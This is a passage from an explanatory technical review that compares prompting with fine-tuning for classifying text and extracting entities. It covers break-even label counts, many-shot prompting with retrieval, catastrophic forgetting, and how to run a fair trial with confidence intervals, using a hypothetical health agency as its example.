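They report the result as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones as the acceptance threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid string gets a better score than a randomly chosen near-miss. Suppose three valid strings have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and three near-misses have losses of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. The valid string has the lower loss in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A model that can't tell valid strings from near-misses has an AUC of about 0.5,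 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Every fine-tuned model passed 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. Prompted models varied much more. Their family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral with up to 32 examples, which fit in every model's prompt. These figures don't measure the gap between the methods, because the fine-tuned models had up to 16 times as many examples.

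Ghosh and colleagues also compared the methods with equal numbers of examples, using models of about 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning did better in most of the models, and its lead grew as they added examples. Prompting did nearly as well as fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

Newer and larger models did not always learn better from a prompt. Llama-2-7B outperformed Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model outperformed the 12-billion-parameter one. Repeating the examples in the prompt reduced accuracy, whereas fine-tuning benefits from several passes over its data. If a prompt has spare room, it is therefore better to add new examples than to repeat old ones.

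Prompting was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same but replaced its digits with letters or with tokens that rarely appear in pretraining data. Prompted Qwen-2.5-7B did worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was much less affected. A team whose texts contain many unusual codes might see a similar difference, though the researchers didn't test this.

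They then tested whether the same strings were difficult for both methods. The losses of the prompted and fine-tuned models correlated positively, but the correlation was below 0.8 and tended to fall as the models learned more. Two versions of a model could therefore have similar scores but make different mistakes.

The comparison may slightly favour fine-tuning, since Ghosh and colleagues took the best of 50 epochs for fine-tuning but the best of only five repetition counts for prompting. They describe no separate validation strings for these choices. But they did little searching for good learning rates, which could have lowered fine-tuning's results. They also tested only full fine-tuning, and no instruction-tuned models.

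### Why the out-of-distribution results differ

To test out-of-distribution performance, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the original grammar. In the first new grammar, "1 3 2" replaced "1 2 3". Prompted and fine-tuned models did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the grammar closest to the original. This seems to contradict the 2023 results on HANS, where fine-tuning was often ahead.

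But HANS has new kinds of sentences while the meaning of "follows from" stays the same. In the grammar test, the rules change, so a string that was an error becomes correct. A model that has learned the original grammar perfectly *should* assign "1 3 2" a low probability. Learning the original grammar better therefore doesn't necessarily help on the new one, and fine-tuning could still have an advantage when the rules stay the same, even if the two methods perform almost equally on the new grammar.

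For the health team, moving from news reports to doctors' notes while keeping the same definition of "disease" is more like HANS, and changing the definition is more like changing the grammar.

Ghosh and colleagues' results on natural language support this explanation. On MNLI, they gave models examples from some genres of text and tested them on both those genres and others. Fine-tuning was ahead in both cases, and its lead on the other genres fits the 2023 results, in which it was often ahead on HANS. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the MNLI results may be unreliable because Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than other models and could have seen the dataset in pretraining. That is possible, but Qwen-2.5-7B was also the best prompted model on the grammar, which it can't have seen, so it may be better at learning from examples.

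The choice of models probably matters too. Prompted with up to 32 examples of the grammar, OPT and Pythia models averaged only 0.64 and 0.61, well below Qwen and Mistral. The 2023 study used only OPT and Pythia, so its results may understate how well prompting works in a better model.

Ghosh and colleagues also object that the 2023 study's scores can't be compared across methods. This objection seems weaker for classification, because Mosbach and colleagues compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer under the same conditions, much as the grammar test does.

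A smaller experiment shows that the better method can depend on the task. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used Qwen2.5-0.5B with 16 examples of each of six word and number tasks. Prompting averaged 89.3%, LoRA 87.9% and full fine-tuning 86.5%. Prompting scored higher than LoRA on naming a country's capital (97.0% to 88.0%) but lower on doubling a number (80.6% to 99.1%). The model had presumably already learned the capitals, so the examples only had to show which task it was. These tasks aren't classification, but they show why an average over several tasks may be a poor guide to a new one.

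### Same model, or best available system?

Comparing the two methods on the same model answers the scientific question of whether fine-tuning on the examples improves performance more than putting them in the prompt. A team usually has a more practical question, such as whether to fine-tune a small model or prompt a much larger one. The answers can differ, and a study of one question may be of little help with the other.

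*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) compares fine-tuning with prompting on deciding whether a user's question is ambiguous and needs clarification. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA was 96.6% accurate, beating all seven prompted baselines, which included the same model without fine-tuning, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, fine-tuning used 3,509 examples, while the prompted models had no task-specific training. The result shows that the fine-tuned small model is a good choice for someone with that much data, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes better use of the same examples than prompting does.

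Which method scores higher can also depend on the choice of large model. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with frontier models on detecting anxiety in social media posts. A small fine-tuned language model narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Luna, but the strongest frontier model scored 0.846, ahead of the best fine-tuned encoder at 0.831. The frontier models were given no labelled examples, so this comparison also doesn't show how well they would have done with a few.

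Pecher and colleagues estimated how many labelled examples a small fine-tuned model needs to match larger prompted ones. They compared fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa with prompted models such as LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o mini on eight classification datasets. On average, the fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples.

This figure compares average scores, but a team that trains only once may get a below-average result. Pecher and colleagues therefore also looked for the point where the fine-tuned model's mean score minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's mean plus one standard deviation. This typically took two to three times as many labels. On AG News, fine-tuning's average score overtook that of in-context learning at 300 examples, but fine-tuning needed 800 to pass the stricter test. Stronger models have come out since, so the break-even points may now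 be higher.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictors in 24 published studies with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. Given instructions but no examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only four of the 38 test sets where the published method had trained on the task's labels.

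They then used 500 training labels, plus a validation set, and measured how much of the remaining gap each approach closed. If Jev scored 60 and the published method 80, for example, a system that scored 70 would close half the gap. The median results over 13 tests were:

| Use of the labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model | 97% |
| Calibrating Jev and searching for better questions | 72% |
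| Fine-tuning smaller encoders, such as RoBERTa | 59% |

Fine-tuning was either the best or the worst of the three, depending on the model. A team that tries only a small encoder might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning isn't worth the effort. The experiment doesn't directly test in-context learning, though, because Jev's prompts contained no demonstrations.

### Running a fair trial

The health team could run its own trial as follows.

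1. Decide whether to compare two methods on one model or two complete systems. For complete systems, different model sizes are acceptable, but the team should still use the same labelled examples for both.
2. Set aside test sentences before trying any prompts or training settings. They should come from the source where the team will use the system, and from different documents than the examples.
3. Draw at least five sets of ten examples from a larger labelled pool. Give each set to both methods, with the same definitions, label names and answer format. If there are only ten labelled sentences, vary their order and the training seed, and treat the result as applying to those ten.
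4. Allow both methods a similar amount of tuning, such as six prompts and six combinations of learning rate and epochs. Any labelled sentences used to choose between them must be separate from the test set and available to both.
5. Test every run on the same sentences, and save the result for each sentence as well as the total score.
6. Report the average difference between the methods, its confidence interval and the scores of all runs, including failed ones.

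Saving the result for each sentence allows a much more precise comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

Suppose the team first wants to classify whole sentences and has 500 for testing. The fine-tuned model is right on 400 and the prompted one on 375, a difference of 5 points. On 50 sentences only the fine-tuned model is right, and on 25 only the prompted one is, so exactly one of them is right on 15% of the sentences. If d is this share and δ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error is

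√[(d − δ²) / n] = √[(0.15 − 0.05²) / 500] = 0.017

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 1.6 to 8.4 points. If the team had kept only the two total scores, the interval would have run from −0.2 to 10.2, and the team couldn't have ruled out a tie.

The team can also work out in advance how many test sentences it needs. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's formula becomes

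n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. To detect a 5-point difference when d is 15%, the team needs 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 464 sentences, and it needs many more to detect a smaller difference.

| True difference | Test sentences needed, if d is 15% |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 |
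| 5 points | 464 |
| 3 points | 1,301 |
| 2 points | 2,936 |

The team can estimate d from a small pilot. These numbers also assume that the sentences are independent, but sentences from the same article are not. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. It is safer to take one sentence from each of many articles, or to calculate a standard error that allows for the grouping.

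This formula doesn't apply directly to extraction, because micro-F1 isn't an average of scores for individual sentences. Instead, the team can use a bootstrap: draw documents at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculate the difference in F1. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences give the interval. For scores that are averages over sentences, *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates paired intervals.

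A confidence interval over test sentences doesn't show how the result would change with different training examples. If fine-tuning leads by 6, 1, 8, −2 and 7 points with five sets of examples, the average lead is 4 points. But the 95% interval over those sets is about −1.3 to 9.3, so the team can't be confident that fine-tuning would win with another set. With ten sets and the same average and spread, the interval would be about 0.9 to 7.1.

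A trial can easily need far more labels than the methods it compares. With 100 test sentences and d at 15%, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. If the observed difference is smaller and the interval includes zero, the team could reasonably choose the method that is cheaper to run and easier to change.

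## How the number of examples and categories changes the result

Many comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning use only a few categories and a few dozen examples, and their results may not hold for larger tasks. Suppose the health agency also wants to sort questions from the public into 150 topics, such as vaccine appointments and food recalls. Five labelled questions per topic make 750 demonstrations. Examples in a widely used dataset with 151 labels average about 22 tokens each. At that length, the demonstrations would take up nearly 17,000 tokens, about four times what Llama 2, an open model from 2023, could process at once.

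### Retrieving demonstrations when the prompt is too short

A short prompt can still work if it shows only the categories that are plausible for the text in question. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, used retrieval to select what the prompt shows. Some of their models had room for only about 110 short customer requests, too few to include one example from each of 150 categories.

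1. A small encoder with 110 million parameters turns every labelled example into a vector.
2. For each new text, the encoder computes another vector, u, and compares it with each stored vector v by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Texts with similar meanings get values close to 1.
3. The 20 most similar examples go into the prompt, with the closest one last.
4. The language model writes a label, and the encoder finds the nearest name in the full label list.

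Milios and colleagues tested this on three datasets of requests to banks and digital assistants. They also fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder in the BERT family, on the same labelled examples. The table shows accuracy with five examples per category.

| Method | BANKING77 (77 labels) | HWU64 (64 labels) | CLINC150 (150 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the label of the nearest example | 78.4% | 69.9% | 82.5% |
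| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.5% | 79.8% | 91.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 retrieved examples | 86.4% | 87.6% | 94.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, prompt filled with retrieved examples | 89.0% | 90.6% | 97.6% |

Retrieval accounted for much of the accuracy, since copying the nearest example's label was already right 70% to 83% of the time. The smaller Llama model added 8 to 18 points. With ten examples per category, its lead over DeBERTa shrank to about one point or less. These results compare complete systems rather than in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same model.

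Retrieval fails when it leaves out the right category. Milios and colleagues found an extreme case in GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments labelled by emotion. For comments labelled "neutral", "neutral" was among the three most common categories in the retrieved examples only 9% of the time. Neutral comments can be about anything, so they don't resemble each other much. The health agency would probably have the same problem with an "other" topic. The team can check by counting how often the right topic appears among the examples retrieved for held-out questions.

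### From ten demonstrations to a thousand

Newer models can read longer prompts, which can now include hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. This is called many-shot prompting. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on five datasets with 6 to 151 labels each, using several open models of about 7 billion parameters. These included existing versions of Llama 2 adapted to read 32,000 or 80,000 tokens. With the 80,000-token version, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average.

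The next table gives the best accuracy each set-up reached with any number of demonstrations.

| Dataset | Labels | Llama 2, 4,000 tokens, random examples | Llama 2, 80,000 tokens, random examples | Llama 2, 80,000 tokens, retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| NLU (assistant requests) | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
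| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 93.8% |

The longer prompt helped least on the dataset with 6 labels and most on the two with the most labels. This makes sense, because 4,000 tokens hold only about 180 examples from Clinic-150, little more than one per label. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illegal advertising, tested models with up to 128 demonstrations and similarly found that accuracy depended much more on the number of examples when there were several categories than when there were two.

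Retrieving similar examples for each query helps less when the prompt is long. On Banking-77, choosing similar examples instead of random ones improved accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Bertsch and colleagues found that, in the longest prompts, using one fixed random set for every query instead of retrieval never lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Their retrieval scores depend on a large labelled pool, about 10,000 sentences for Banking-77, so the scores don't show how well retrieval would work with only a few labelled examples.

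Retrieval is still much cheaper for the agency's 750 labelled questions. Putting all 750 in every prompt would add about 67 million tokens over 4,000 queries, compared with 1.8 million for 20 retrieved examples. The long prompt would be cheaper only if caching cut the price of a repeated token to under 3% of the full price. Using only 20 examples may also lose little accuracy. In Milios and colleagues' tests with five examples per category, filling the prompt instead of stopping at 20 examples improved Llama 2 70B by only 1 to 2.5 points.

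### Prompting and fine-tuning with the same number of examples

Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, both with LoRA and by training all its parameters. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the accuracy of the best many-shot prompt, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning usually gave the highest accuracy, but it needed far more examples than would fit in a prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

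These results seem to conflict with earlier experiments in which fine-tuning did better with only 16 to 70 examples. A likely reason is that Bertsch and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a classification head, while Mosbach and colleagues and the T-Few recipe trained the model to answer in words. Llama 2 7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a classification head has about 25,000 weights for 6 labels and about 618,000 for 151. A set of 1,000 examples provides about 167 per label when there are 6 labels, but fewer than 7 per label when there are 151.

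Bertsch and colleagues gave the classification head a better start than random weights by copying each label's weights from the model's existing weights for the first token of the label's name. But two labels that begin with the same word, such as "top up failed" and "top up limits", would presumably start with identical weights, so the model would have to learn the whole difference between them from the examples.

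A more recent experiment supports this explanation. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, fine-tuned two kinds of model on the same examples. One was DeBERTa-v3-large with a new classification head. The other was Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model that they trained with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model. Qwen chose its answer by letter from a list, so it kept its original output layer.

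DeBERTa and Qwen were compared with Jev, a commercial model that Šuppa and Kopčan also tested. Jev was given descriptions of the categories but no examples. On CLINC150, 100 training examples left 50 of the 150 categories without an example. DeBERTa's macro-F1 was 76.3 points below Jev's, while Qwen's was only 2.6 points below. With 2,500 examples, DeBERTa was still 17.2 points behind and Qwen was 0.4 points ahead. Qwen could use a category's description to choose it without any examples, but DeBERTa's classification head could learn a category only from examples.

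The head probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two models also differ in size and original training. Training length matters too. When Iqbal and colleagues changed the training schedule and the way they chose checkpoints, DeBERTa's macro-F1 on CLINC150 with 1,000 examples rose from 51.5 to 77.4. Milios and colleagues trained a different DeBERTa model until it stopped improving, and it reached 91.9% on the same dataset with 750 examples. A new head can therefore learn 150 categories from five examples each, but a poor training recipe can hide this.

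### Does the model learn a rule or look up similar examples?

A model with 1,000 demonstrations in its prompt might combine them into a general rule for each category, or it might find the few demonstrations most like the query and rely on their labels. Bertsch and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by restricting the model's attention.

One experiment divided the demonstrations into blocks. Each demonstration could draw only on earlier text in its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt, while the query could draw on every demonstration. With blocks of 50, no demonstration could draw on more than 199 others, however long the prompt was. Even so, the model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on Banking-77.

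With the block size fixed, adding more blocks raised accuracy greatly, as long as each block had at least about ten examples. So the model benefited mainly from attending to more examples when it processed the query, and much less from relating distant examples to one another. This fits the idea that the model looks up similar examples. Retrieval results on Banking-77 also support this idea. Llama 2 with a 4,000-token prompt reached 93.2% with retrieved examples, more than the 80,000-token version reached with random ones.

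The experiment doesn't rule out rule learning altogether, because the query could still attend to every demonstration and the model may have combined information from many of them at that stage. Demonstrations also need to attend to some of their neighbours, since accuracy fell almost to zero when blocks contained fewer than ten demonstrations.

If models use long prompts mainly to look up similar examples, those prompts should help less when similar wording or meaning is a poor predictor of the right category. Results on data tables are consistent with this. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares a prompted Qwen model with a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. On splice, a dataset of DNA sequences, going from 8 to 512 examples raised the random forest's accuracy from 46% to 91%, but Qwen's only from 41% to 49%.

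The effect of neighbouring demonstrations also explains why sorting them by label can lower accuracy so much. Grouping 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150 by label lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama 2 by 25.7 points. Most of each demonstration's neighbours then had the same label, so the model had few nearby examples of other categories for comparison. Sorting had little effect in short prompts, where most labels appear only once or twice. Random reordering also mattered less as prompts grew, changing fewer than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. A team that exports its examples from a spreadsheet organised by category should therefore shuffle them before putting them in a long prompt.

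### When more demonstrations stop helping

Stronger models may need fewer demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose but levelled off early. The models gave fewer invalid answers as the prompt grew, so part of the improvement came from learning which labels were allowed. A written list of labels might have achieved some of that gain with a much shorter prompt.

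Bertsch and colleagues' average gain of 36.8 points also excludes tasks on which other researchers had found little benefit from long prompts. One was Discovery, which asks for the word that links two sentences. Accuracy on it was close to zero with any number of demonstrations.

With only a few categories, extra demonstrations may make no difference or even lower scores. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models on AG News, which has four topics, with zero to eight demonstrations. Scores did not rise steadily, and a model's size did not predict how much it benefited. However, the test used only 200 articles, so a score of around 80% would have a standard error of nearly 3 points, and some of the variation may be due to chance.

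*The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) found a clearer difference between models in classifying software requirements. With 10 to 20 selected examples, Llama-3.1-8B beat a fine-tuned BERT model by 1%. With more examples, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stayed level or improved, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B got worse. A team should therefore plot its own model's accuracy against the number of examples, perhaps at 10, 50, 200 and 750, and stop adding examples where the curve flattens.

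### Arbitrary labels and shortened prompts

Milios and colleagues renamed their categories "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. Like "foo" and "bar" in the tests with short prompts, these labels force a model to learn each category from the examples. Accuracy fell in all their models, but it still improved with more demonstrations at about the same rate as with the original names.

In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used number labels in much longer prompts. They tested Qwen3-4B on the same five datasets as Bertsch and colleagues, with about 128,000 tokens of context, enough for several thousand demonstrations. After LoRA training on each task, the model scored 85.4% on TREC-fine and 97.4% on Clinic-150. A small model can therefore handle 151 numbered categories, but some of its accuracy may come from training on the same tasks, which could have taught it what some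 of the numbers meant.

Seeger and colleagues mainly studied how to save memory by storing only part of the model's intermediate results for the prompt. When they kept results for about 33,000 tokens, the Clinic-150 score of a model trained with the full prompt fell from 97.4% to between 12% and 60%, depending on which results the system discarded. Much of the drop came from long, rambling answers that contained several numbers. Models trained under the same memory limit scored 95% to 98%.

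Using fewer demonstrations also saves memory, but it lowers accuracy when there are many labels. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested five tasks with large label sets, cutting memory use by a factor of three to eight. Dropping demonstrations reduced accuracy sharply as the savings increased, while a compression method trained for the purpose reduced it only slightly. A team that runs its own model should repeat its accuracy test after turning on any memory-saving option.

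None of these experiments tests a leading commercial model of 2026 with thousands of demonstrations. Such models can read very long prompts, but it remains uncertain how much filling those prompts with labelled examples would improve their results.

### How many examples a small classifier needs

Pecher and colleagues found that small fine-tuned classifiers needed about 100 labelled examples on average to break even, but this number varied enormously between tasks. The table compares the best fine-tuned model on each dataset with the best prompted one.

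| Dataset | Categories | Examples needed to beat a prompt without demonstrations | Examples needed to beat a prompt with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 30 | 250 |
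| Spoken commands (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 | 50 |

The median in the last column is about 340, so 100 examples would often be too few to beat the best prompted model. Pecher and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models needed more examples on tasks with two categories than on tasks with more. This seems to contradict the evidence that fine-tuning becomes harder with more categories.

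But none of their datasets has more than 14 categories, and the topics in DBPedia are easy to tell apart. Several of the two-category tasks require a model to understand a passage or judge grammar, which a larger model can already do fairly well. In this range, the difficulty of the task probably matters more than the number of categories. So a team with two categories can't assume that a few hundred examples will be enough.

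Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, tested models on 16 datasets and also found that smaller fine-tuned models could still beat larger ones prompted with a few examples.

### Political and harmful content

Fine-tuning can have a very large advantage when the categories are subtle and there are many labelled examples. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on ten datasets in five languages. They prompted and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B, and fine-tuned smaller encoders such as RoBERTa. The final version of the paper came out in May 2026, but the models are older.

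Fine-tuning the language models worked better than in-context learning in 28 of 33 cases. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for three of the datasets, averaged across categories and weighted by category size.

| Task | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best fine-tuned language model | Best prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan news articles | 86.5 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Fake news in English | 89.3 | 94.5 | 62.3 |
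| Harmful tweets in Bulgarian | 96.6 | 94.6 | 86.4 |

On partisan articles, prompting a language model worked almost as well as fine-tuning one, but on fake news it scored more than 30 points lower. When classifying news as left, centre or right, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.2 after fine-tuning and 41.6 when prompted without examples. Detailed written rules improved results on harmful tweets but generally worsened them on political leaning.

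The Bulgarian scores are less impressive than they look because about 97% of the test tweets are harmless. A classifier that always answered "harmless" would score about 95.5 on this measure. The best encoder scores only slightly higher, and the best fine-tuned language model scores lower.

The study also gave fine-tuning far more examples, with training sets of 645 to about 45,000 texts, while the prompts had at most ten examples per category. More examples in the prompt would not necessarily have closed the gap. On partisan articles, Llama's score fell from 75.1 with one example per category to 58.7 with ten. The articles average 735 tokens, so the longer prompt contained nearly 15,000 tokens of news. Maggini and colleagues also found no consistent improvement from choosing diverse examples instead of random ones.

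### Has the break-even point moved?

Prompted models have improved since Pecher and colleagues' study, so a small classifier should now need more examples to outperform them. Iqbal and colleagues provide the best recent evidence. They trained models on 100 to 5,000 examples, or on the full training set, and looked for the smallest training set at which the 95% confidence interval for a model's lead over Jev was entirely above zero.

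| Dataset | Categories | Jev's macro-F1 | Examples DeBERTa needed | Examples Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 51.4 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 75.2 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types (TREC) | 6 | 92.2 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Home assistant requests (HWU64) | 64 | 90.8 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 97.8 | not reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500 |

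Both studies used TREC. In Pecher and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model overtook the best prompt without demonstrations at 30 examples. Iqbal and colleagues estimate that DeBERTa's average score passed Jev's at about 765 examples, roughly 25 times as many, although DeBERTa-v3-large is stronger than the small encoders in the earlier study. The ratio is only approximate because the two studies divided the data differently.

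Jev may also have seen TREC in training. A version of Nimble-9B, a similar but open model, had a macro-F1 of 96.3 when its training data included public TREC questions, compared with 87.2 for the earlier version. If training on TREC also raised Jev's score, the break-even point would be lower on a private dataset.

The break-even point has therefore probably risen for small encoders, at least where the category names are clear and the prompted model is already accurate. It remains low for hate speech, where Jev does badly. The results for Qwen, a newer open model, are more encouraging for fine-tuning in general, because it needed far fewer examples than DeBERTa on most of the tasks. On CLINC150, however, Qwen's lead was only 0.4 points, and the lead disappeared when Iqbal and colleagues chose the training settings using only the labelled examples in the budget.

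The two datasets with the most categories were also easier than their category counts suggest, because for each request, every model chose from a list of about 20 options that always included the right answer. A real system would first have to find the right list. When Iqbal and colleagues used a simple classifier for this step, it chose the wrong list for 6% to 7% of requests, and every model lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy.

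A large label set doesn't always favour prompting, because the label names may not explain the categories. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests without examples, Jev matched or beat the published method on five of six test sets with two labels, but on none of the five with more than 300. Jev typically scored 87% as high as the published method when there were up to ten possible answers, and 61% as high when there were a hundred or more. One of the hardest tasks was to match texts to 737 techniques for attacking computer systems, for which Jev was given only names and descriptions.

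## When the categories change or facts must be combined

In-context learning has its clearest advantages when the labels change or when an answer depends on several facts. Most comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning keep the label set fixed throughout training and testing, but a working system's labels may change. During an outbreak, for example, the health agency might revise its 150 topics for public questions every week. It might also want answers that depend on several statements in its handbook.

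### A label set that changes every week

Suppose this week the agency splits "vaccine appointments" into "routine vaccines" and "outbreak vaccines", and drops "heatwave shelters". A team that uses a prompt can make these changes in four steps.

1. Edit the list of topics and define the two new ones.
2. Relabel the old "vaccine appointments" demonstrations, and add a few if either new topic has too few.
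3. Delete the demonstrations for "heatwave shelters".
4. Run the new prompt on test questions whose labels have had the same update.

A change to the prompt takes effect with the next query. If the scores fall, the team can restore the previous prompt. A team that retrieves demonstrations for each query edits the stored examples instead.

A team that fine-tunes has to do the same labelling, then train the original model on the full revised set, choose a checkpoint, test both old and new topics, and replace the model in use. A training run may cost only a few dollars, so the main burden is the delay and the checking, which the team has to repeat every week.

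### Training only on the new categories

Training last week's fine-tuned model only on examples of the new topics often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model learns the new categories but performs much worse on the old ones.

Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner*, measured the damage with Mistral-7B. They divided each dataset's categories into 7 to 10 batches and trained with LoRA on one batch at a time, without keeping earlier examples. The table compares accuracy over all categories after the last batch with that of a prompted system and a model trained on all categories together.

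| Dataset | Categories | Fine-tuned on one batch at a time | Prompted | Fine-tuned on all categories together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 150 | 51.3% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| Banking | 77 | 27.8% | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| DBpedia | 70 | 39.0% | 84.2% | 95.7% |
| HWU | 64 | 38.4% | 86.6% | 90.4% |

The best of the fine-tuning methods designed to reduce forgetting reached only 57% to 76%, though it used an older model.

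The prompted system changes no parameters of the language model. When a category arrives, the model summarises 20 of its examples and writes short tags for its training texts, such as "paycheck deposit". A small encoder turns the tags into vectors, and the system stores their average, μ. For a new text, it compares each tag vector z with every category's average by Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

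The matrix Σ records how much tag vectors usually vary in each direction, so a difference counts for less in directions where they vary more. The system averages the distances over the text's tags, puts the summaries of the nearest categories (at most three) in the prompt, and asks the model to choose. The final prompt contains summaries of labelled examples instead of the examples themselves, so this isn't strictly in-context learning.

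Fine-tuning on all the categories together still beat prompting by 3 to 12 points with about 9,000 to 10,000 examples. Prompting did better with around ten examples per category, but Momeni and colleagues trained LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, which may be too low for so few examples.

Their rule against keeping old examples made forgetting much harder to avoid. A team that still has its old data should retrain on the old and new examples together before concluding that fine-tuning can't handle new categories.

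### Forgetting in entity extraction

In extraction, missing labels are a problem in new sentences as well as old ones. If the health team marks only symptoms in "Measles causes a rash", the model learns that "Measles" is not an entity. *Exploring Stability-Plasticity Trade-offs for Continual Named Entity Recognition* (2025) suggests that this may worsen forgetting.

In *FSE*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) added types in stages, with each stage's training sentences marked only for that stage's types. They added six OntoNotes types one at a time and the 66 FewNERD types in eight groups. The table shows macro-F1 after the last stage.

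| System | OntoNotes | FewNERD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned in stages, asked for all types at once | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| Same model, asked for one stage's types at a time | 74.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 67.2 | 47.9 |
| FSE, fine-tuned in stages with protection against forgetting | 89.2 | 63.7 |
| FSE, retrained on all types together | 90.1 | 66.8 |

After the first stage, Llama had scored 78.3 on OntoNotes and 73.6 on FewNERD. When its OntoNotes score later collapsed, it still had most of the knowledge it needed. Each training prompt had named a single type, while the final test named all six. Most of the performance returned when the researchers went back to asking for one type at a time. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that models often lose the connection between a task and what they know, more than the knowledge itself.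 On FewNERD, though, asking for one type at a time recovered only part of the loss.

FSE is a small extractor built on BERT. Before each new stage, the existing model labels the new sentences with the old types. Training then combines these predictions with the human labels for the new types, so "Measles" would keep its disease label if the old model had found it. With this method, FSE came within about 1 to 3 points of full retraining. The health team could use the same method even if it had deleted its old examples.

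GPT-5 apparently received only the list of types, while FSE had large training sets. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well in-context learning would have done with a few examples of each type.

### Long prompts can also harm old categories

Adding a category to a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can make the other categories harder to recognise. On FewNERD, GPT-5's average score fell from 59.0 with one group of types in the prompt to 47.9 with all eight. FSE's score after full retraining hardly changed, going from 66.6 to 66.8, so GPT-5's drop was not simply due to harder tests.

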